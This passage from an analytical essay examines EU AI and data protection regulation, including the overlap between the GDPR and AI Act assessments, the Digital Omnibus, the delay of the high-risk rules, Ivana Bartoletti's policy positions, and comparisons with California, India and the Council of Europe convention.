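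| Main questions | Is this use of data necessary and proportionate? What are the risks, and how will the organisation reduce them? | Which groups could the system harm, and how? Who oversees it, and what happens if harm occurs? |
| Authority | Data protection authority, which the organisation must consult if a high risk remains | Market surveillance authority, which receives the results |

Much of the content will be the same, since both documents describe the system, the people it affects and the measures against harm. The case of the Finnish borrower who lost points for living in the countryside illustrates the differences. In a data protection assessment, the lender would consider whether it needs to know where he lives at all, while in a fundamental rights assessment it would consider how the score affects rural applicants as a group, even if it may lawfully use the address. According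 to the Commission, a deployer should carry out the two assessments together to avoid overlap.

A study for the European Parliament's industry committee found this insufficient. Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) write in *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* that the two assessments differ in scope, supervision and procedure, which creates "duplication and uncertainty". They find the same problem with the duties to inform people and to keep logs. They also find it unclear how people can correct or erase their data once a complex model has been trained on it. A language model does not store personal data in separate records that can be deleted, as a customer database does.

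Their brief was to look for obstacles to a competitive European AI industry, so they were bound to see a second assessment mainly as a burden. They still accept that many of the duties are reasonable individually, and their proposals are moderate. In the short term, they want joint guidance from the authorities and mutual recognition of assessments. Later, they want legislators to clarify who is responsible for what, and eventually to consolidate the EU's digital laws.

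### "Cherished yet reformed"

In the OVE article, Bartoletti proposes that the GDPR be "cherished yet reformed". She calls it "dignity-based legislation" that recognises how deeply a breach of privacy can hurt people, for example when a flawed algorithm shuts them out of an essential service. She wants it to have "one clear interpretation" across the member states, because conflicting guidance from national authorities makes business harder.

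Bartoletti's complaint is narrower than that of Graux and colleagues. She objects that many authorities interpret the GDPR differently, while they object that two laws impose similar requirements on the same company. Even if every data protection authority in Europe agreed on how to read the GDPR, the bank would still have to do both assessments and deal with two authorities. Her proposal would help most with questions the GDPR leaves open, such as erasing data from a model. The two positions are closest on joint guidance, which Graux and colleagues also want.

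Commentators disagree about how serious the problem is. Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* criticises a report for claiming, without evidence, that the GDPR's "large degree of fragmentation" undermines the EU's digital goals. Bartoletti gives no example in her article either.

A single interpretation could also slow enforcement. The Italian authority acted against ChatGPT before its counterparts did, and Bartoletti welcomed some of the results. If the authority had needed to wait for a common European position, OpenAI would probably have made changes later. A common position also doesn't always settle the matter. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, concluded that authorities must decide case by case whether an AI model contains personal data.

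### The Digital Omnibus and the GDPR

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Some of the changes resemble what Bartoletti had asked for. The Commission wanted to replace national lists of the cases that need a data protection impact assessment with EU-wide ones, and to introduce a common template for the assessments.

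Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus* explains that, under other parts of the Omnibus, information would no longer count as personal data for a company that has no reasonable means of identifying the person. A firm that trained a scoring model on bank records without names might then be free of all GDPR duties, including the duty of fairness that Bartoletti and Xenidis rely on. Clifford Chance's *All aboard the Digital Omnibus?* (2025) also lists lighter duties for companies when people exercise certain data rights, and higher thresholds for reporting incidents.

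Digital rights groups objected strongly to the package. Noyb called it "the biggest attack on privacy rights in years", according to Agence Europe's *‘omnibus’ simplification package marks start of long battle over EU’s digital framework*. EDRi's *Beyond Simplification* (2026) argues that the changes go far beyond simplification because they affect the GDPR's scope, its legal grounds for using data and its protection of sensitive data. The European Trade Union Institute concluded that the proposal would weaken employees' data rights, as netzpolitik.org reported in *Digitaler Omnibus* in November 2026.

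The member states have since rejected the most disputed change. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that their position, which the Council of the EU announced on 21 October 2026, keeps the present definition of personal data. They also want national portals for reporting cyber incidents instead of the single European portal that the Commission had proposed. Rudl (2026) adds in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that companies could train AI on personal data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest", though people could object. The European Data Protection Board would issue guidance so that all authorities treat pseudonymised data (data with the names replaced by codes) in the same way.

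That guidance is close to Bartoletti's "one clear interpretation", but only for one concept. The new rules on AI training, however, widen what companies may do with people's data, which she had not asked for in the OVE article. She welcomed the Commission's "regulatory streamlining" in that article, but she wrote it about half a year before the Omnibus appeared, so it cannot count as support for the package. She has made no known statement on the Omnibus itself.

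The text may still change. *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv, describes how a split in the largest political group halted Parliament's talks. Rudl expects Parliament to agree its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the member states can begin only after that.

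## Innovation, implementation and influence outside Europe

The push to simplify EU digital law comes largely from worry about growth. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, made the most influential case for it in a September 2024 report on competitiveness for the European Commission. Campolo (2024), in *A European digital model based on values*, quotes his finding that Europe "largely missed out" on the digital revolution the internet brought. Only four of the world's top 50 technology companies are European.

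Draghi counted about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He argued that such regulation burdens small companies most. Between 2008 and 2021, nearly 30% of the European start-ups that reached a billion-dollar valuation moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States.

Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the AI Act at the Commission, told Spence in *The inside story of the EU's AI Act* that the law is "perhaps too broad". He says Parliament and the governments kept adding obligations during the negotiations when they should have refined the text.

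Mazzini agrees that hiring software belongs in the high-risk class. But he doubts one set of requirements is specific enough for so many uses, and would have preferred rules adapted to each sector. Without technical standards, a small vendor of CV software has to guess how much testing and documentation is enough, while a large one can pay lawyers to work it out.

He also considers the ban on emotion recognition in schools and workplaces too rigid, because the software might help teachers support their pupils. Bartoletti doubts that software can read feelings from faces at all, and if she is right, it will not help teachers in this way. His point about small vendors is stronger. If he and Draghi are right, the Act adds a fixed cost to the companies whose growth Europe most needs.

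### Bartoletti's reply

In her interview with Computer & Automation, Bartoletti describes the Act as part of ordinary European product regulation. This is accurate, and it implies that AI companies can operate under safety rules as makers of lifts and medical devices do. But the comparison fails on the point that worries Mazzini, because the technical standards for high-risk AI were not ready when companies needed them, whereas a lift manufacturer can look up the standard for a brake.

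Bartoletti has better evidence that Europe's lag has causes other than regulation. In FEPS's October 2024 podcast *A digital union based on EU values with Ivana Bartoletti*, she calls it "too simplistic" to blame regulation for the lack of a European Google or Amazon. She points to American venture capital, American companies' greater willingness to take risks, and the US government's role in building infrastructure. She says Europe still specialises in "mid-tier" technology and invests too little in software research.

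The dates support her argument, since Google and Amazon were already very large companies when the GDPR began to apply in 2018, and the AI Act's high-risk rules do not yet apply. In his report, Draghi also blames scarce risk capital, a fragmented single market and industries stuck in established technologies, so he and Bartoletti agree on much of the diagnosis.

Bartoletti told Campolo that Europe has "great strength in R&D investment", but Draghi's report found that European companies spent about €270 billion less on research and innovation than American ones in 2021.

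Bartoletti also blames market concentration for Europe's lag. She says in the podcast that the largest platforms are "walled gardens" and that not even an American start-up could become the next Google. In her OVE article she cites Draghi's warning that consolidation can stifle innovation, though he also recommended in the same report that telecoms mergers be made easier so that European companies could grow. Concentration may explain why newcomers fail today, but neither it nor Europe's dependence on foreign technology explains why the first winners were American. That dependence is at least as much a result of the lag as a cause.

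Bartoletti offers the EU's fine on Apple as an example of regulation that helps the economy. The Commission imposed it in April 2025 under the Digital Markets Act, a law meant to open markets that large platforms control. The fine shows that the EU enforces the law, but it does not show that the economy grows as a result, and she gives no figures for this.

Her claim that trust leads people to use AI is also mostly assertion. Lopez Research's *Harnessing AI* (2025) summarises her view that the public must trust AI before society can gain its benefits, and Dixit (2025), in *AI and trust*, quotes her advice that companies need trust to compete. Magnus Brunner, a European commissioner, makes the same argument for the Act's "guardrails" in Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook* (2026). None of these sources gives data on adoption.

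One of Bartoletti's remarks counts against the claim. In the podcast, she says people are "quite happy" to give up personal data in return for something else, although she adds that she does not mean they are OK with it. Evidently people will use services they do not trust. Trust may matter more to a hospital that buys diagnostic software, because the hospital must answer for mistakes, but she does not make this distinction.

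Finally, she accepts simplification, calling the Commission's streamlining "welcome" in the OVE article, where she also opposes weakening the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. This is a policy preference that evidence could not settle. She thereby concedes that some rules cost more than they need to, but she does not say which of the Act's duties she would simplify. She also does not say how a small vendor would pay to comply with the rest, so Mazzini's main objection stands.

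### Advice to companies and governments

Bartoletti told AI Magazine in May 2026 that most organisations do not know which AI systems they run, who is responsible for them or which decisions they influence. She therefore tells companies to audit which systems they run and what those systems do before choosing any controls.

This is sensible preparation for the Act, though she presents it as general governance advice. A company cannot tell whether any of its AI systems are high-risk, or whether it is their provider or deployer, until it has listed them. An audit might reveal, for example, that recruiters have started asking a chatbot to rank applicants. DLA Piper's *Diritto intelligente* (2026) also found in June that very few organisations had turned awareness of the rules into working governance.

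In her interview with Dixit, Bartoletti wants companies to tell customers when they are dealing with AI and how they can challenge its output. Since August 2026, the Act has required that people be told when they are dealing with a chatbot, but for most low-risk systems it does not require an explanation of how to challenge the output. She also wants companies to build in privacy and security from the start, and to train staff in scarce skills such as privacy engineering.

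Bartoletti is stricter about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as booking a trip or making a payment. In a talk in India, she said an agent should ask its owner before using very personal information. She also told AI Magazine that the law needs a principle of "non-delegable responsibility", under which an organisation that deploys an agent could not shift the blame to the agent, a supplier or the user. The Act divides duties between provider and deployer, which gives each some room to blame the other. Under her principle, a bank whose agent wrongly closed a customer's account would have to answer for any foreseeable harm, even if another company had built the agent.

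Bartoletti told Samaan that schools should teach people about AI. But she said it is "totally unfair" to hold individuals responsible for their own safety online, which she considers the job of companies and governments.

She recommends that Europe spend more on new technologies such as quantum computing and help banks, carmakers and other established industries use AI. She does not think building another Google should be the priority. She also wants to treat the data large platforms hold as a public good and open it to smaller developers. That could help some of the start-ups Mazzini worries about, although it would not reduce their compliance costs.

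No article-by-article guidance by Bartoletti on complying with the Act has been found.

### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's annex, and a year later for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. By late 2025, preparations were clearly behind schedule. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* describes slow progress on standards and guidelines, and delays in setting up national enforcement authorities. In September 2025, Draghi had asked for a pause in this stage of the Act until its drawbacks were better understood.

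In November 2025 the Commission proposed linking the start of the rules to the availability of standards and other support. Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) puts the longest possible delay at 16 months. Negotiations ran close to the August deadline. On 2 May 2026, Compliance Kit's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus (Proposal November 2025)* (2026) warned that this deadline was still legally binding and that companies should prepare for it.

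The EU then moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the annex and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, the latest dates that the proposal allowed. The European Commission notes that the same package also tightened the Act by adding the ninth banned practice.

The postponement gives official support to Mazzini's complaint about missing standards. It does not show that the duties themselves are excessive, because they stay largely the same. In *AI omnibus* (2026), the industry association DIGITALEUROPE called the delay "a necessary pause" and wanted to use it for deeper simplification. The people whom these systems assess must wait 16 more months for most of the protections that Bartoletti praises.

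No comment by Bartoletti on the delay has been found. In early 2026, while the wider Digital Omnibus was still a proposal, she said in Outsourcing Today's *Ivana Bartoletti, Wipro's Global Privacy and AI Governance Officer* that it was meant to reduce the burden of compliance "while maintaining regulatory objectives", and that efficient compliance can become an advantage for responsible companies. Her description is favourable but close to the Commission's own, and she did not discuss whether the particular changes would maintain those objectives.

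### California and the American contrast

Bartoletti rejects the adage "America innovates, China copies, Europe regulates", which, according to Il Sole 24 Ore, is heard constantly. In the FEPS podcast, she cites as a counterexample a Californian bill on the safety of the largest AI models, which she expected to encourage investment in safer technology.

It was a poor choice because Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, ten days before the podcast came out. Bartoletti also contrasted the bill, which applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, with the "more far reaching" risk-based European approach. But the bill also had a computing-power threshold, and the EU uses one when deciding which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk.

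Bartoletti suspected that some large companies backed the bill because it favoured big players, and mentioned Elon Musk's support. But OpenAI and Meta opposed it, and its cost threshold exempted small developers. Mazzini makes a similar complaint about the AI Act with better reason, because a start-up that sells high-risk software has to comply whatever its size.

Later events support her argument better. In September 2025 Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI in ways that discriminate against workers or applicants. Bartoletti was right that American companies face legal constraints, but she exaggerated when she said in India that "every single state" was regulating AI, and she defined regulation too broadly when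 she included tariffs.

The patchwork of American rules also burdens vendors of hiring software. Axios reports that Europe hopes to attract investment with rules that may be more restrictive but are consistent across the member states. This comparison is a good response to the claim that only Europe burdens its companies, but it does not show that Europe's burden is the right size.

### Advice to India

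Bartoletti's comments on India are harder to reconcile with her defence of the Act. On 18 February, Business Today's *India Can Scale AI Like UPI Success* (2026) reported her talk at a New Delhi summit. According to a transcript on Dailymotion, she told the audience not to copy other countries, because Europe has "the European AI Act, which doesn't suit India". She described the Act as ex-ante legislation, which imposes duties before any harm occurs, and said it comes from "a culture that is completely different".

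Bartoletti called India's "techno-legal" approach "a clever one". It avoids a single overarching law, focuses on AI's real-world effects and uses technology to solve part of the problem. She recommended going step by step: "we see harms, we intervene, and we see if existing legislation is sufficient". If it is not, the government can add non-binding guidance or binding law.

In March she also told Aryan (2026), in *Technolegal approach of India on AI pragmatic*, that soft guidelines are more practical because nobody can predict where AI will be in a few years.

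Some of this fits Bartoletti's earlier views. *Wipro Chief Hails India's Key Role in AI Ethics* (Arora, 2023) reports that she was already praising India's data protection law as robust and different from the GDPR. She also argues to both Indians and Europeans that good governance helps innovation.

Bartoletti can praise the "Brussels effect" without arguing that other countries should copy the Act. The term describes how companies around the world adopt EU rules because they want to sell in Europe. An Indian company that sells CV software in Germany must comply with the Act whatever the law in India is, so Europe can influence companies abroad while India writes its own rules.

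*Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) contrasts the hope that the Act will become a global standard with the view that it is one of several approaches whose makers can learn from one another. In 2024 Bartoletti was close to the first view, and told the FEPS podcast that it was not a bad thing for Europe to be "the super regulator in the world". By 2026 she was closer to the second, saying that other countries could learn from India.

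Bartoletti's reasons are more open to objection than her conclusion. If AI changes too fast for binding rules in India, it also changes too fast for them in Europe. She therefore needs the cultural difference to justify treating the two places differently, but she does not explain which features of Indian law or society matter.

Waiting for harm also conflicts with the 2023 study, in which she and Xenidis treat bias as foreseeable and call organisations negligent if they take no precautions. If software in an Indian company ranks women's applications lower, the women see only their own rejections, so there may be no visible harm to prompt the government to act. The approach Bartoletti praised is weakest against this kind of risk, yet in the same talk she named AI's effect on women as the risk that India most underestimates.

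Bartoletti works for an Indian company and was speaking to an Indian audience, which may explain some of her emphasis. Debroy (2026), in *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, reports that other experts there also advised against copying the EU or the United States. Krishnan (2026), in *India's AI governance push takes center stage at summit*, notes that India was still working out how to enforce responsible AI at home, so Bartoletti was praising a design whose results nobody could yet judge. She consistently thinks that each country should write its own rules, but she is inconsistent about whether those rules should apply before or after harm occurs.

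### The Council of Europe's convention

The 2023 study favoured a different route to global influence, a Council of Europe treaty that countries outside the organisation could join. Such a treaty sets common minimum protections and lets each country choose its own laws. This would fit Bartoletti's work advising India better than the Brussels effect does.

The Council of Europe adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. It requires the countries that join to:

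- protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law wherever public authorities, or companies acting for them, use AI
- address the risks from other private companies, either by applying the convention's obligations to them or by other suitable measures
- assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and consider banning uses that are incompatible with human rights
- give people whose rights AI seriously affects enough information to challenge decisions, and a way to complain.

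National defence is outside the convention, and countries may exempt activities that protect national security. Their freedom in how they deal with private companies is a larger gap for Bartoletti's purposes, since private companies make many hiring and lending decisions. On equality, however, the convention goes further than the Act. Countries commit to adopting or keeping measures that aim to overcome inequalities, which resembles the duty to promote equality that she and Xenidis found lacking in the Commission's draft. Countries have wide discretion in how they meet this commitment.

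The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and Norway were among the first to sign, and Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine followed in 2025. Signing alone does not bind a country to the convention. To take effect, it must be ratified by five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members. None had ratified it by mid-2025, though some may have since. India took no part in the negotiations and had not signed by that point.
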